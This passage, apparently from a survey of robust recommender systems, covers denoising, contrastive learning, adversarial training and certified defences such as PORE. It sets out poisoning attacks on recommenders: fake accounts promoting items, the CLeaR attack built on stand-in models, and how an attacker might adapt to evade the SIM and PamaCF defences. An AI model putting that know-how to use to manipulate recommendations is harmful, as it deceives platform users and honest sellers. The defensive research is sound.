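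During training, squared errors make the first novel pull on the model's predictions ten times as hard as the second. With the R1-norm, the two pull equally hard, because the slope of an error's length is the same however long the error is.

This protects items from each other's errors, but it does little for the item that has the bad rating. If the model is off by 0.5 on 24 ratings of a book and by 4 on one false rating, the false rating pulls eight times as hard as each of the others, just as it would with squared errors.

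The R1-norm also reduces the influence of genuine ratings of popular items, because items that more people rated have longer lists of errors. If every prediction is one point off, each rating has a tenth as much influence on training for an item with 10,000 ratings as for an item with 100. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on news data, the method lowered the NDCG@20 of matrix factorisation from 4.57% to 4.01% before they added any noise.

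### Penalising sensitivity to the input

Rec-Denoiser uses a penalty designed for sequential models built from transformers, neural networks that weigh each item in a history against the others. It penalises the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when one of the inputs changes slightly. If an entry is 3, shifting that input by 0.1 shifts the output by about 0.3. If training reduces the entry to 0.5, the same shift changes the output by about 0.05.

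Zhang and colleagues report that this penalty makes sequential recommenders much less susceptible to noisy histories. But the Jacobian describes only the effect of small changes, and a misclick can be a large change because it replaces one item's embedding with another's. A less sensitive model may also respond more slowly when a viewer really switches from cartoons to documentaries. Rec-Denoiser combines the penalty with a learned mask that switches off suspicious items, so it is partly a purification method.

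### Restoring hidden data

Self-supervised learning adds a second training task whose answers come from the data themselves. A denoising autoencoder hides part of a table, such as the record of who clicked what, and trains a network to restore it:

total loss = recommendation loss + λ × the sum of the squared differences between the restored table and the original

Some methods apply this denoising to the attributes of users and items, or to the links between users. Others, such as CDAE, drop the separate recommendation loss and recommend the items with the highest restored values.

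Training a network to restore hidden clicks favours clicks that fit a pattern. The network can restore a reader's hidden crime novel from the other crime novels she clicked, but nothing else in her history is related to the golf manual. With squared error, the best guess for a hidden entry is the share of readers with similar histories who clicked the item, so if one in a hundred of them did, the network predicts 0.01 instead of 1.

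For the same reason, a denoising autoencoder is weak against errors that many people make. If a misleading headline attracted 60% of similar readers, the best prediction is 0.6, and the network learns the mistake as a preference. Hiding data only removes clicks and never adds false ones, so training teaches the network to fill gaps more than to ignore false clicks.

Newer methods use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise in many small steps. Training typically adds a little random noise to the embeddings at each step and teaches a network to reverse it. Zhang and colleagues give RecDiff and DiffKG as examples of this approach. Real misclicks may not distort embeddings the way random noise does, so a network that removes the artificial noise well may not correct for misclicks as well.

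### Comparing two altered copies of the data

Contrastive learning makes two altered copies of the data and trains the model to give each user similar embeddings in both. *Self-supervised Graph Learning for Recommendation* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced SGL, which applies this method to LightGCN. LightGCN builds embeddings from those of neighbouring users and items, so one false link also affects users and items further along the graph.

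At the start of each pass through the training data, SGL makes two copies of the graph and deletes each link from each copy with a fixed probability. LightGCN then calculates one embedding per user from each copy, written z′ and z″. The contrastive loss, called InfoNCE, is

loss(u) = −ln [exp(s(z′ᵤ, z″ᵤ) / τ) / the sum over all users v of exp(s(z′ᵤ, z″ᵥ) / τ)]

The function s is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which ranges from −1 to 1, and τ is a setting called the temperature. The sum includes user u. SGL calculates the same loss for items, then adds both losses to the BPR loss and the usual penalty on large parameters.

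Suppose a site has three users and τ is 0.2. One user's two embeddings have a similarity of 0.9, and her first embedding has similarities of 0.5 and 0.1 with the other two users' second embeddings. The three exponentials are 90.0, 12.2 and 1.6, so the fraction is 0.87 and the loss is 0.14. If the similarity of 0.5 rose to 0.8, the loss would rise to 0.49. Training lowers the loss by pulling the user's two embeddings together and pushing other users' embeddings away from hers.

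A low temperature τ concentrates the push on the most similar users. In this example, the user at 0.5 gets about six times as strong a push as the user at 0.1. With τ at 1, the push would be only 1.3 times as strong. Wu and colleagues found that τ worked poorly at both 0.1 and 1.0, and they recommend tuning it carefully between those values.

SGL should help with noise because the two embeddings can match only if they don't depend much on any one link. Deleting a reader's link to one of twenty crime novels hardly changes her embedding, so the model can keep relying on her taste for crime fiction. An isolated misclick has no similar links to make up for its deletion, so the model should learn to rely on it less.

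Wu and colleagues tested SGL's resistance to noise by adding 5% to 20% false interactions to the training data while leaving the test data unchanged. SGL lost less accuracy than LightGCN on both Yelp and Amazon books, and the difference grew with the noise. On Amazon books, SGL with 20% false interactions still beat LightGCN with none. That result partly reflects SGL's higher accuracy without noise, where its recall@20 was 0.0478, compared with 0.0410 for LightGCN.

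On the Yelp data, SGL also reached its best result after 18 passes through the training data, compared with 720 for LightGCN. Each pass took 15.2 seconds for LightGCN and 60.6 seconds for a version of SGL that compares each user only with others in the same small batch. If that version also needs only 18 passes, it would train in about 18 minutes, compared with three hours for LightGCN.

### When random deletion removes the wrong link

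Random deletion treats misclicks and genuine purchases alike. If each has a 20% chance of deletion, a misclick remains in both copies 64% of the time, and the comparison then does nothing to reduce its influence. It is missing from exactly one copy 32% of the time, the same rate as for a genuine purchase.

Randomly dropping 20% of the links from each copy of the data matters most for customers with few links. Someone with 100 purchases loses about 20 from each copy, and the rest still describe her tastes. Someone with two purchases loses at least one from a given copy 36% of the time and both 4% of the time. If the missing purchase was the informative one, the training loss teaches the model to ignore the difference that purchase made.

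On a sparse Alibaba fashion dataset, Wu and colleagues found that deleting different links at each layer of the network worked slightly better than deleting the same links at every layer. They suggest that a link missing from one layer can reappear in another, so users with few purchases keep some connection to the graph.

Later methods choose more carefully which links to delete. KGCL guides this choice with a graph of facts about the items, and KACL learns which links are important and keeps them. Zhang and colleagues present KGCL as a response to the risk that random changes destroy useful interactions. But the more a method relies on its own estimate of which links matter, the more it resembles purification and the more harm an error in that estimate can do.

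### Training two models to agree

In *Learning Robust Recommenders through Cross-Model Agreement*, Wang, Jose and colleagues (2021) looked for a sign of noise other than high loss. They trained four recommenders on MovieLens-100K, a small set of film ratings, and counted every rating as a click. They then treated films a user rated 4 or 5 as genuine preferences and films rated 1 or 2 as noise.

Two models disagreed about a film if one gave it a probability of at least 0.5 and the other gave it less. Disagreement was significantly more common on the low-rated films. Two copies of the same model, trained from different random starting points, showed the same pattern.

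Their method, DeCA, trains the recommender f alongside g, which is a simple matrix factorisation model:

loss = −(the expected log-probability of the recorded clicks, given the preferences f predicts) + α × KL(g, f) + (1 − α) × KL(f, g)

KL divergence measures how far apart two probabilities are. With α at 0.5, if f gives a click a probability of 0.9 and g gives it 0.8, the last two terms add 0.04 to the loss. If g gives it only 0.4, they add 0.65. When only the more complex model has learned a click, this larger penalty pulls its prediction back towards the simple model's.

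The first term allows for clicks that don't reflect a preference. Two more small models estimate how likely a user is to click an item she likes and one she doesn't. Suppose f gives a reader a 40% chance of liking an article she clicked, and people who like it click 90% of the time. If people who don't like it click 10% of the time, the first term adds 1.42 to the loss. If the headline is clickbait and they click 60% of the time, the term adds only 0.35, so the model can account for the click without predicting that she liked the article.

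The method depends on the simple model learning only genuine patterns. The simple model may fail to learn a rare but genuine taste, and then it pulls the better model away from that taste. Both models learn from the same table, so they may both learn a mistake that thousands of people made. In the PLD comparison described earlier, DeCA improved matrix factorisation but made LightGCN slightly worse.

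### Why contrastive recommenders can be easier to poison

Contrastive methods keep overall accuracy stable when the data are noisy, but they can make it easier to promote a particular item. *Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) compared LightGCN with four contrastive recommenders built on it. Fake accounts, equal in number to 1% of real users, promoted the target items using either randomly chosen filler items or the paper's own attack, CLeaR. The table gives the targets' hit ratio in the top 50 on film ratings from DouBan, product reviews from Epinions, and MovieLens-1M.

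| Recommender | DouBan, random | DouBan, CLeaR | Epinions, random | Epinions, CLeaR | MovieLens, random | MovieLens, CLeaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | 0.10% | 0.23% | 0.42% | 0.95% | 0.20% | 0.24% |
| SSL4Rec | 0.19% | 1.81% | 0.82% | 5.56% | 0.38% | 0.46% |
| SGL | 0.38% | 1.01% | 1.51% | 4.15% | 0.21% | 0.52% |
| SimGCL | 0.58% | 1.59% | 1.17% | 3.42% | 0.40% | 0.84% |
| XSimGCL | 0.59% | 1.00% | 1.61% | 4.70% | 0.34% | 0.50% |

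Every contrastive model had a higher hit ratio than LightGCN, but the size of the difference varied. Under the random attack, SGL's hit ratio was almost four times LightGCN's on DouBan and Epinions, but almost the same as LightGCN's on MovieLens. On a fourth dataset, from Yelp, the contrastive models again had higher hit ratios, but all the hit ratios were below 0.03%.

Wang, Yin and colleagues trace the weakness to the way InfoNCE pushes embeddings apart. BPR pulls users towards the items they have clicked, which are mostly popular, so users and popular items cluster together. Obscure items appear in training mostly as items the user did not click, so BPR pushes them away from the cluster. InfoNCE pushes all embeddings apart, which breaks up the cluster and leaves obscure items closer to more users.

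In Wu and colleagues' tests on Amazon books, the most popular 0.83% of items accounted for 40% of LightGCN's recall but only 29% of SGL's. This shift toward less popular items helps honest sellers of obscure products, but it also helps attackers, who usually promote obscure items.

CLeaR exploits this by choosing fake interactions that both spread the embeddings out further and raise the target's rank. Against SGL on Epinions, the hit ratio was 1.68% with the spreading part alone, 2.19% with the ranking part alone, and 4.15% with both.

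The CLeaR attack is normally built with full knowledge of the target model, but an attacker can build it on a stand-in recommender instead. On DouBan, its hit ratio against SGL then fell only from 1.01% to 0.89% with LightGCN as the stand-in, and to 0.84% with a different graph model.

To argue that InfoNCE causes the spreading, Wang, Yin and colleagues prove that an upper limit on the loss falls when the embeddings vary more evenly across directions. They treat lowering this limit as equivalent to lowering the loss, but the two are not equivalent, because a loss can fall while its upper limit stays the same. Their measurements support the conclusion more directly, since the contrastive models' embeddings varied more evenly than LightGCN's.

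Two years later, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires*, found the same weakness on DouBan, Epinions and Gowalla, a record of visits to places. They also proposed a defence called SIM, which looks for suspicious items instead of suspicious accounts or clicks. After each pass through the training data, it does the following:

1. It finds the few main directions along which the item embeddings vary, and measures how poorly those directions describe each item.
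2. It flags the items whose error is far above the average, by a chosen number of standard deviations.
3. During the next pass, it adds a penalty on the similarity between each flagged item and the users closest to it.

The table shows the targets' hit ratio in the top 50 under CLeaR, with XSimGCL as the backbone.

| Defence | DouBan | Epinions | Gowalla |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36% | 1.64% | 0.15% |
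| GraphRfi | 0.03% | 1.48% | 0.05% |
| BOD | 0.28% | 1.62% | 0.13% |
| DCF | 0.22% | 1.58% | 0.13% |
| SIM | 0.00% | 1.44% | 0.03% |

SIM had the lowest hit ratio on all three datasets without reducing recall. BOD and DCF, designed for misclicks, did little against the attack. On Epinions, even SIM removed only 12% of the targets' exposure. Wang, Gao and colleagues attribute this to sparse data, where separating an item from its closest users may break some of its few genuine links.

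SIM can also penalise honest sellers. If the errors followed a bell curve and the threshold were three standard deviations above the average, about 55 of the 40,706 items on Epinions would exceed it with no attack at all, and the tests had only 10 target items. CLeaR wasn't designed to get past SIM. An attacker adapting to SIM would look for fake interactions that promote the target while keeping its embedding close to the main directions.

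The size of the threat is also uncertain. When CLeaR attacked an undefended XSimGCL model on Epinions, the target items' hit ratio was 4.70% in the 2023 tests and 1.64% in the 2025 tests. A site that uses contrastive learning can measure its vulnerability by attacking its model with and without the contrastive loss and comparing the target items' hit ratios. Overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, since in both papers it stayed stable while the target items were recommended more often.

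## Adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares a recommender for the most damaging error of a given size, whereas regularisation and contrastive learning make it less sensitive to random errors. Each training step finds the small disturbance that would raise the model's loss most, then adjusts the model to predict well despite it.

### Why recommenders disturb embeddings

Adversarial training comes from image recognition. A digital photograph is a grid of brightness values, so an attacker can alter every value slightly without changing what a person sees. In a well-known example, such changes made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Researchers responded by training classifiers on altered pictures.

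*Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation* (He, He and colleagues, 2018) explains why recommenders can't copy this directly. BPR's input is a triple of identifiers, and an identifier can't be changed slightly. Changing user 512 to user 513 makes the triple describe another person, who may prefer the other item.

He and colleagues disturbed the embeddings because those are numbers and can change by any amount. To test how fragile the embeddings were, they trained matrix factorisation with BPR on the Gowalla visit data and then shifted every embedding by a length of ε. With ε at 0.4, random shifts lowered NDCG@100 by 1.6%, while shifts in the most damaging directions lowered it by 21.2%. With ε at 1, the damaging shifts lowered NDCG@100 by 55.4%, although accuracy on the training triples fell by only 5.1%. They conclude that the model had learned a complicated function that fits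 the training data but generalises badly.

This experiment measures fragility but doesn't simulate an attack, because nobody outside the company can edit its embeddings directly. An attacker with a fake account can change them only by influencing training, and can't choose the worst direction for every embedding at once.

### One step of APR

Adversarial Personalised Ranking (APR), the method He and colleagues built on this finding, adds a second term to the BPR loss:

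APR loss = BPR loss(Θ) + λ × BPR loss(Θ + Δ), where Δ is the disturbance of length at most ε that makes the BPR loss largest

Θ stands for all the embeddings, and λ sets the weight of the disturbed loss. Researchers call this a min-max problem because the disturbance maximises the loss while training minimises it.

Suppose a user has the embedding (1, 0), the item she chose has (0.6, 0.2), and the other item has (0.4, 0.5). Let ε be 0.1 and λ be 1, and suppose only the user's embedding is perturbed.

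1. Calculate the ordinary loss. The items score 0.6 and 0.4, so the gap is 0.200 and the loss is 0.598.
2. Calculate the gradient, which gives the direction in which a change to the user's embedding raises the loss fastest. Here it points along (−0.2, 0.3), the other item's embedding minus the chosen item's.
3. Scale that direction to length 0.1, which gives the disturbance (−0.055, 0.083). The user's embedding becomes (0.945, 0.083), the gap falls to 0.164 and the loss rises to 0.615.
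4. Add the two losses to get the combined loss of 1.213.
5. Shift the original embeddings in the direction that lowers the combined loss, treating the disturbance as fixed. With a step size of 0.1, the gap widens from 0.200 to 0.392.

An ordinary BPR step would widen the gap only to 0.297. APR widens it more mainly because its combined loss counts the triple twice. An ordinary step of twice the size would widen the gap to 0.395, slightly more than APR does.

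APR adds pressure to shrink differences between items that don't help the ranking. The user's second entry is 0, so the items' second entries (0.2 and 0.5) have no effect on her scores. But the difference between them makes her ranking easier to disturb, because the disturbance shrinks the score gap by ε times the distance between the two items' embeddings, or 0.1 × 0.36. The ordinary step leaves this difference at 0.300, while the APR step reduces it to 0.292.

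The full method disturbs all three embeddings, which in this example would lower the gap to −0.025 and make the model rank the items in the wrong order. The size of ε therefore matters a good deal, and *Towards Robust Recommendation* notes that it is hard to control during training. He and colleagues start from a model already trained with BPR, because a model that hasn't begun to overfit gains little from the disturbances, and they suggest using validation data to decide when to stop.

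On data from Yelp, Pinterest and Gowalla, APR improved accuracy over BPR by 11.2% on average. These tests used ordinary data, so they do not measure resistance to fake accounts. *Understanding the Effects of Adversarial Personalized Ranking Optimization Method on Recommendation Quality* (2021) links APR to a stronger preference for popular items.

### Flat minima and a cheaper form

APR has to calculate two gradients per step, one to find the disturbance and one to update the model. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free*, looked for a way to avoid the extra work. They first found that APR performed about as well without the ordinary BPR term, so they dropped it and split the remaining loss in two:

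disturbed loss = ordinary loss + sharpness

Sharpness is how much the loss can rise within a distance ε of the current embeddings. In the worked example it is 0.615 − 0.598, or about 0.016. A model with low sharpness is in a broad valley of the loss, where small shifts in any direction raise the loss only slightly. Broad valleys, or flat minima, tend to go with better predictions on new data.

Sharpness is roughly ε times the length of the gradient, which is also 0.016 in the example. Penalising that length directly would be slow. SharpCF, their method, instead penalises changes in the model's scores over time:

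penalty = λ × the average over a batch of clicks of (score now − score E passes ago)²

With E set at 3, a click whose score has risen from 1.0 to 1.4 over three passes through the data adds a penalty of 0.16λ to the batch total before averaging. The only extra work is storing old scores, so each pass takes about as long as with BPR. The penalty starts after 200 ordinary passes.

| Data | Recall@10, BPR | Recall@10, APR | Recall@10, SharpCF | Seconds per pass, BPR | Seconds per pass, APR | Seconds per pass, SharpCF |
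|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 0.204 | 0.227 | 0.235 | 16.5 | 30.5 | 17.1 |
| Gowalla | 0.115 | 0.124 | 0.130 | 28.3 | 50.1 | 28.7 |
| Yelp | 0.035 | 0.040 | 0.041 | 45.8 | 88.6 | 46.1 |
| Amazon books | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.027 | 127.8 | 230.1 | 128.9 |

Chen and colleagues' theory motivates this penalty but doesn't strictly imply it. Their derivation ends with an earlier loss minus the current loss. Minimising that difference would raise the current loss, which ordinary training lowers, so they square the difference and then replace the losses with scores.

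SharpCF was not tested against fake accounts either. The argument for flat minima relies on a bound that assumes the training data and future data come from the same source. A poisoned site violates that assumption because its training data includes fake accounts, while the people it serves are real. SharpCF may even preserve an attack's effect, since the model learns from the fake accounts during the first 200 passes and the penalty then discourages changes to what it has learned.

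### Disturbing images and histories

Some recommenders use inputs that can be altered slightly, such as item images. *Adversarial Training Towards Robust Multimedia Recommender System* (2018) introduced AMR, which trains a recommender against disturbances added to these images. AMR matches a real threat more closely than APR does, because sellers control their own product photographs, but it does not protect against false clicks.

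A sequential model turns each item in a user's history into an embedding, so a trainer can shift those embeddings by ε, as APR does. But as with Rec-Denoiser's penalty, these shifts are much smaller than the change a real misclick causes. For example, replacing an item at (0.6, 0.2) with one at (−0.5, 0.7) moves the embedding by 1.2, or 12 times an ε of 0.1. Searching for the worst replacement item would be more realistic but slow, because a 20-item history and a 40,000-item catalogue allow about 800,000 single-item replacements. In the side-by-side test in Zhang and colleagues' survey, adversarial training failed on sequential models.

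### Adding helpful artificial users

*Towards Robust Recommendation* argues that shifting parameters doesn't match the way poisoning works, since an attacker adds users rather than changing the parameters. The survey presents Adversarial Poisoning Training (APT), from *Fight Fire with Fire*, as an answer. APT also adds users, but it designs their profiles to lower the model's average error on the recorded data. They are called ERM users, after empirical risk minimisation, the term for lowering that average. According to the survey, they offset the effect of the attacker's accounts, which stay in the data.

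APT's artificial users are designed to reduce the error on the recorded data, which include the fake ratings, and this should limit how much they help. Suppose a restaurant has 10 genuine ratings averaging 2 and 100 fake ratings of 5. The single prediction that best fits all 110 is about 4.7, so an artificial user that reduces the error on that restaurant would help the attacker. APT should therefore work best on items with many genuine ratings, but attackers usually promote items with few.

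### Giving vulnerable users larger disturbances

APR limits disturbances to the same size, ε, for every user. *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024) argues that poisoning harms some users much more than others, so a single ε is either too small to protect the vulnerable users or large enough to make recommendations worse for the rest. Its method, Vulnerability-Aware Adversarial Training (VAT), also disturbs user and item embeddings but adapts the size of the disturbance to each user. It treats the users whose records the model fits most closely as the most vulnerable, on the reasoning that a model that fits a user's data closely also absorbs more of the attacker's data.

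Some of the same researchers looked for a mathematical reason to vary ε. In *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) analysed a simplified recommender with one item to explain why adversarial training often makes recommenders more accurate, though it tends to make image recognition models less accurate on clean data.

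Each of n users either likes the item (r = 1) or dislikes it (r = −1). A user's embedding u starts at r × ū plus random noise, where ū is a fixed average embedding, so the embeddings of users who like the item cluster around ū and the rest cluster around −ū. The item's embedding v starts as the average of r × u over all users. The system predicts that a user likes the item if the product of u and v is positive. The user's recommendation error is the probability that this prediction is wrong, given the randomness in the item's starting embedding.

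The first theorem starts with a model that has had some number of ordinary epochs, or passes through the data, and compares two ways of training it for one more. The adversarial epoch gives a lower error than the ordinary one if the noise is small compared with the length of ū and

ε < min(‖u‖, ‖ū‖) / (η × λ)

where ‖u‖ is the length of the user's embedding and η is the step size. The second theorem proves the same when the data contain fake users, provided that no entry in their embeddings exceeds a set limit. The third and fourth give upper and lower bounds on how much the error falls in each later adversarial epoch, on clean and on poisoned data. Both bounds rise as ε rises towards the limit, which is the argument for giving each user as large a disturbance as she can tolerate.

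### How far the theorems reach

The proof of the first theorem depends on how one epoch changes a user's embedding:

- ordinary: new u = u + η × r × v
- adversarial: new u = (1 − ηλε / ‖u‖) × u + (1 + λ) × η × r × v

Ordinary and adversarial training epochs both move a user's embedding towards an item she likes and away from one she dislikes. The adversarial epoch moves it 1 + λ times as far and also shrinks the old embedding slightly, so earlier mistakes count for less.

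Nearly all of the advantage comes from λ. With a step size of 0.001, a λ of 1 and an embedding of length 1, an ε of 0.5 shrinks the old embedding by 0.05%, while λ doubles the movement towards the item. The proof still holds if ε is 0. There is then no disturbance and the adversarial loss is the ordinary loss counted twice, so ordinary training with a doubled step size would have the same advantage. The condition on ε is also very loose, since with these values it allows anything below 1,000, while the experiments use values up to 1.

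A lower error one epoch later may mean only that the model is learning faster, so the theorem doesn't show that adversarial training produces a better final model. Chen and colleagues' experiments give better evidence for that. After 200 epochs of BPR training, continuing with BPR brought only marginal gains, while switching to APR brought substantial ones.

The choice of users is a larger problem for claims about poisoning, because every real user in the simplified recommender has already rated the item and training uses that rating. Even if fake accounts have shifted the item's embedding, each epoch moves a user who dislikes the item away from its new position. A promotion attack targets people who have not rated the item, and the theorems don't cover them. The simplified recommender also has only one item, so it can't represent a rise in the target's ranking.

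The noise assumption makes the problem easy. If the length of ū is five times the noise, only about one user in 3.5 million begins on the wrong side of the line dividing likes from dislikes, so the two errors the theorem compares are both close to zero for almost everyone.

Zhang and colleagues list the Gaussian model as a limitation and plan to relax it. They also ran an experiment that doesn't rely on the theorems and supports varying ε. On Gowalla, they measured NDCG@20 for five users as the disturbance grew. Each user's score improved up to a point and then dropped sharply, and that point differed from user to user.

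### PamaCF

Their method, Personalised Magnitude Adversarial Collaborative Filtering (PamaCF), sets ε separately for each user. They prove that the largest disturbance a user can tolerate rises with the length of her embedding, and turn this into a formula:

ε for user u = ρ × σ((‖u‖ − m) / m)

Here m is the average length of all users' embeddings, ρ is the upper limit on ε for every user, and σ is the sigmoid function from BPR. With ρ at 0.9, a user whose embedding has average length gets an ε of 0.45, while a user with an embedding twice as long gets 0.66 and one with an embedding half as long gets 0.34. In each triple, the user's ε also applies to both items.

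They tested PamaCF against four black-box attacks. Each attack used fake accounts equal to 1% of users and had five unpopular target items. The table gives results for matrix factorisation on Gowalla. The second column is Recall@20 without an attack, and the columns after it give the percentage of users who had a target item in their top 50 recommendations.

| Defence | Recall@20 | Random attack | Bandwagon attack | DP attack | Rev attack |
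|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.35 | 0.148 | 0.120 | 0.201 | 0.246 |
| APR | 13.06 | 0.201 | 0.184 | 0.034 | 0.261 |
| SharpCF | 13.20 | 0.204 | 0.169 | 0.303 | 0.350 |
| PamaCF | 13.48 | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.021 | 0.079 |

PamaCF raised Recall@20 by an average of 13.84% over the undefended model across the Gowalla, Yelp and MIND news datasets. It cut the attacks' success by 44.92% compared with the best rival defence, according to the paper's introduction, but the results section gives 49.92% for the hit ratio. The 11 reductions in the hit-ratio table average about 49%.

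These percentages represent small numbers of people. Of Gowalla's 29,858 users, about 44 saw an average target under the random attack, and PamaCF reduced that to about 21. The attacks were weak to begin with, so the test gives little evidence of how PamaCF would hold up against one that reached a large share of users.

The accuracy gains also depend on the backbone model. PamaCF improved Recall@20 on clean Gowalla data by 19% with matrix factorisation, but by only 5% with LightGCN and 3% with neural matrix factorisation. The undefended matrix factorisation model may have been badly tuned. Its NDCG@20 rose from 7.16% on clean data to 8.17% after the DP attack, and poisoning shouldn't improve a well-trained model. Chen and colleagues report a Recall@20 of 16.7% for undefended matrix factorisation on a Gowalla dataset of the same size, higher than PamaCF's 13.5%, though the two groups may have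 divided the data differently.

None of the four attacks was designed to evade PamaCF. An attacker who knew its formula would probably target users with short embeddings, because PamaCF perturbs those embeddings the least.

### Defending against the wrong goal

APR and similar methods train the model to withstand disturbances that make its recommendations worse in general. Most attackers only want to get one item into people's lists, and they can do that with little effect on overall accuracy.

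Zhang and colleagues reply that any attack, including a promotion attack, "inevitably" increases users' recommendation error, so training against error also defends against promotion. Their own results don't support this. On Yelp, the DP attack put the targets in the top 50 for 0.223% of users, up from zero, while the undefended model's Recall@20 rose from 3.76% to 3.87%. On Gowalla, the random attack lowered recall only from 11.35% to 11.31%, within the variation between runs.

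In the Gowalla table, accuracy and resistance to attack also move in opposite directions. SharpCF was more accurate than the undefended model but left the targets more exposed under all four attacks, and APR left them more exposed under three. These differences are small and vary a lot between runs, and APR reduced exposure under every attack on Yelp, and on Gowalla with LightGCN as the backbone. But the pattern also appears under stronger attacks. In the test by Xu and colleagues described earlier, adversarial training raised the hit ratio of an average attack on Yelp sixfold.

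One possible explanation is that adversarial training treats fake clicks as real preferences, so it makes the false preferences more robust along with the true ones. Suppose the user at (1, 0) in the worked example is a fake account and the item it chose is the one the attacker wants to promote. APR then trains the model to rank that item above the other for every embedding within 0.1 of the fake account's, and that region may include real users with similar tastes.

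The training also does little to keep the target's score low for everyone else. BPR lowers an item's score for a real user only when it happens to draw that item as the unclicked one in a triple. Gowalla has 40,981 items and about 25 training clicks per user, so each pass draws a particular target for only about 18 of the 29,858 users.

Poisoning works by moving embeddings, so a model that tolerates small shifts in its embeddings could plausibly tolerate poisoning of items with many genuine clicks. But if a place on Gowalla has 10 genuine visitors and fake accounts equal to 1% of users add another 299, the attacker largely determines the place's embedding, and the shift is far too large to count as a small disturbance.

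APT answers the part of the objection about how false data enter the system, because it changes the data as an attacker does. But its artificial users are still designed to minimise general error, so it doesn't address the attacker's goal. VAT and PamaCF keep the general objective and change only the size of the disturbance. The strongest evidence that this adjustment can be enough is PamaCF's lower exposure in every reported test, at least against weak attacks that weren't designed to beat it.

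Attacks from 2025 and 2026 make the mismatch worse. IndirectAD (Mao et al.) uses too few fake accounts to have much effect on a loss averaged over all users, and AlignPoison leaves most users' recommendations almost unchanged.

A defender could match the training to the threat by choosing disturbances that raise a possible target's score instead of the general loss. Because she doesn't know which item an attacker will pick, she would have to sample unpopular items during training, which takes extra computation. A simpler option is to change how she tunes the existing methods, by running a few promotion attacks on the validation data and recording the targets' hit ratio alongside accuracy. On Gowalla, choosing ε and λ by validation accuracy alone would have favoured SharpCF over no defence, but this check would have shown that SharpCF gave the targets more exposure.

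## Guarantees that hold against any attack of a given size

Running promotion attacks on validation data tests a recommender against only those attacks, and there are too many possible attacks to try them all. MovieLens-100k has 1,682 films, and a fake account can give each film one of five ratings or leave it unrated, so a single account has more than 10¹³⁰⁸ possible profiles.

A certificate is a proof that covers all of those profiles. Jia and colleagues define it for one user at a time. If an attacker adds at most e fake accounts, whatever they rate, at least r of the user's N recommended items will come from a set that the tester fixes in advance. If that set is the user's list before the attack, at least r of those recommendations will remain. If it is the user's held-out test items, r / N is the certified precision, the guaranteed minimum share of test items in the list under any such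 attack. Certified recall divides r by the number of test items.

### Many recommenders, each trained on a small sample

Jia and colleagues' method, PORE, can use any recommendation algorithm:

1. Draw a random sample of s users and train a recommender on their ratings alone.
2. Have it name one or more items for each user in the sample. It names nothing for anyone else, because many algorithms can't serve users who were not in their training data.
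3. Repeat this many times, and calculate the share of all the recommenders that named each item for each user.
4. Recommend to each user the N items with the largest shares.

This works because a small random sample probably contains no fake accounts. A recommender trained on a sample without fake accounts gives the same recommendations as it would have without the attack. The proof assumes that the attacker controls every vote from a recommender whose sample includes a fake account.

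Suppose a site has 1,000 readers and each sample contains 100 of them, so each reader is in 10% of the samples. Each recommender names two books per reader, and the site shows them only the book with the most votes. Before any attack, book A has a share of at least 0.08, and its strongest rival, book B, has at most 0.03.

If the attacker adds three accounts, 72.9% of the possible samples still contain no fake accounts. A's share is therefore at least 0.08 × 0.729, or 0.058. B keeps at most 0.03 × 0.729, or 0.022. It can gain at most 0.027, the share of samples that contain both the reader and at least one fake account. B's total is at most 0.049, so A stays ahead.

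| Fake accounts | Samples with no fake account | A's share, at least | B's share, at most | Gap needed before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 0.072 | 0.037 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 81.0% | 0.065 | 0.043 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 72.9% | 0.058 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| 4 | 65.7% | 0.053 | 0.054 | 0.052 |

The last column comes from the theorem, which turns these steps into a condition on the shares before the attack. With n genuine users, A must lead B by more than

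gap = s / (n + e) × C(n + e, s) / C(n, s) − s / n

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b users from a. A's lead is 0.08 − 0.03 = 0.05, which is enough for three fake accounts but not for four. That doesn't mean an attack with four accounts would succeed, only that the proof can't rule it out.

A's lead can't exceed 0.10, because only 10% of the recommenders have the reader in their training sample. A certificate against six fake accounts requires a lead of 0.087, and one against seven requires 0.107, so no reader on this site can have a certificate against seven, however strongly the recommenders agree. Cutting the sample to 50 users raises the maximum from six fake accounts to 13, but each recommender is then trained on half as many users.

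### Estimating the shares

There are more than 10¹³⁹ ways to choose 100 users from 1,000, so no site can train a recommender on every such group. Jia and colleagues trained 100,000 recommenders and used the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard statistical method, to calculate a lower limit for each share they wanted to protect and an upper limit for each rival share.

The certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong for even one user. On MovieLens-100k, which has 943 users, that 0.1% is split among about 1.6 million user-item pairs, so the lower limit for each pair is very cautious. If 8.5% of 100,000 recommenders name an item, its lower limit is about 8.0%. With only 1,000 recommenders, the same 8.5% would give a lower limit of about 4%, and the guarantee would cover fewer fake accounts.

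The theorem applies to a vote over all possible samples, but a real site uses only the samples it has drawn. If two items have nearly equal shares of the vote, the site's list could differ from the one the theorem describes.

### Why longer lists are easier to protect

PORE extends bagging, an older way of combining classifiers by vote. Jia and colleagues had previously proved a guarantee for bagging, and they adapted it to recommenders as a baseline. This baseline compares each item only with its strongest rival, whereas PORE uses the fact that an attacker who wants to remove an item from a list of ten must lift ten other items above it.

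Suppose the site in the example shows ten books instead of one, and the ten strongest rivals of book A have a combined share of 0.12. To push A out of the list, all ten would need a share of more than 0.08, or more than 0.80 between them. Each recommender names only two books, so the attacker has to divide her votes among the rivals. The theorem's condition becomes

0.08 > (0.12 + 2 × gap) / 10

With 14 fake accounts the gap is 0.326 and the right side is 0.077, so A is certain to stay in the list. With 15 it is 0.086 and the guarantee no longer holds. Comparing A with B alone would have given a guarantee for three fake accounts.

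On MovieLens-10M, a dataset of about 10 million ratings, the adapted bagging method had a certified precision of zero with just one fake account, while PORE still gave a guarantee.

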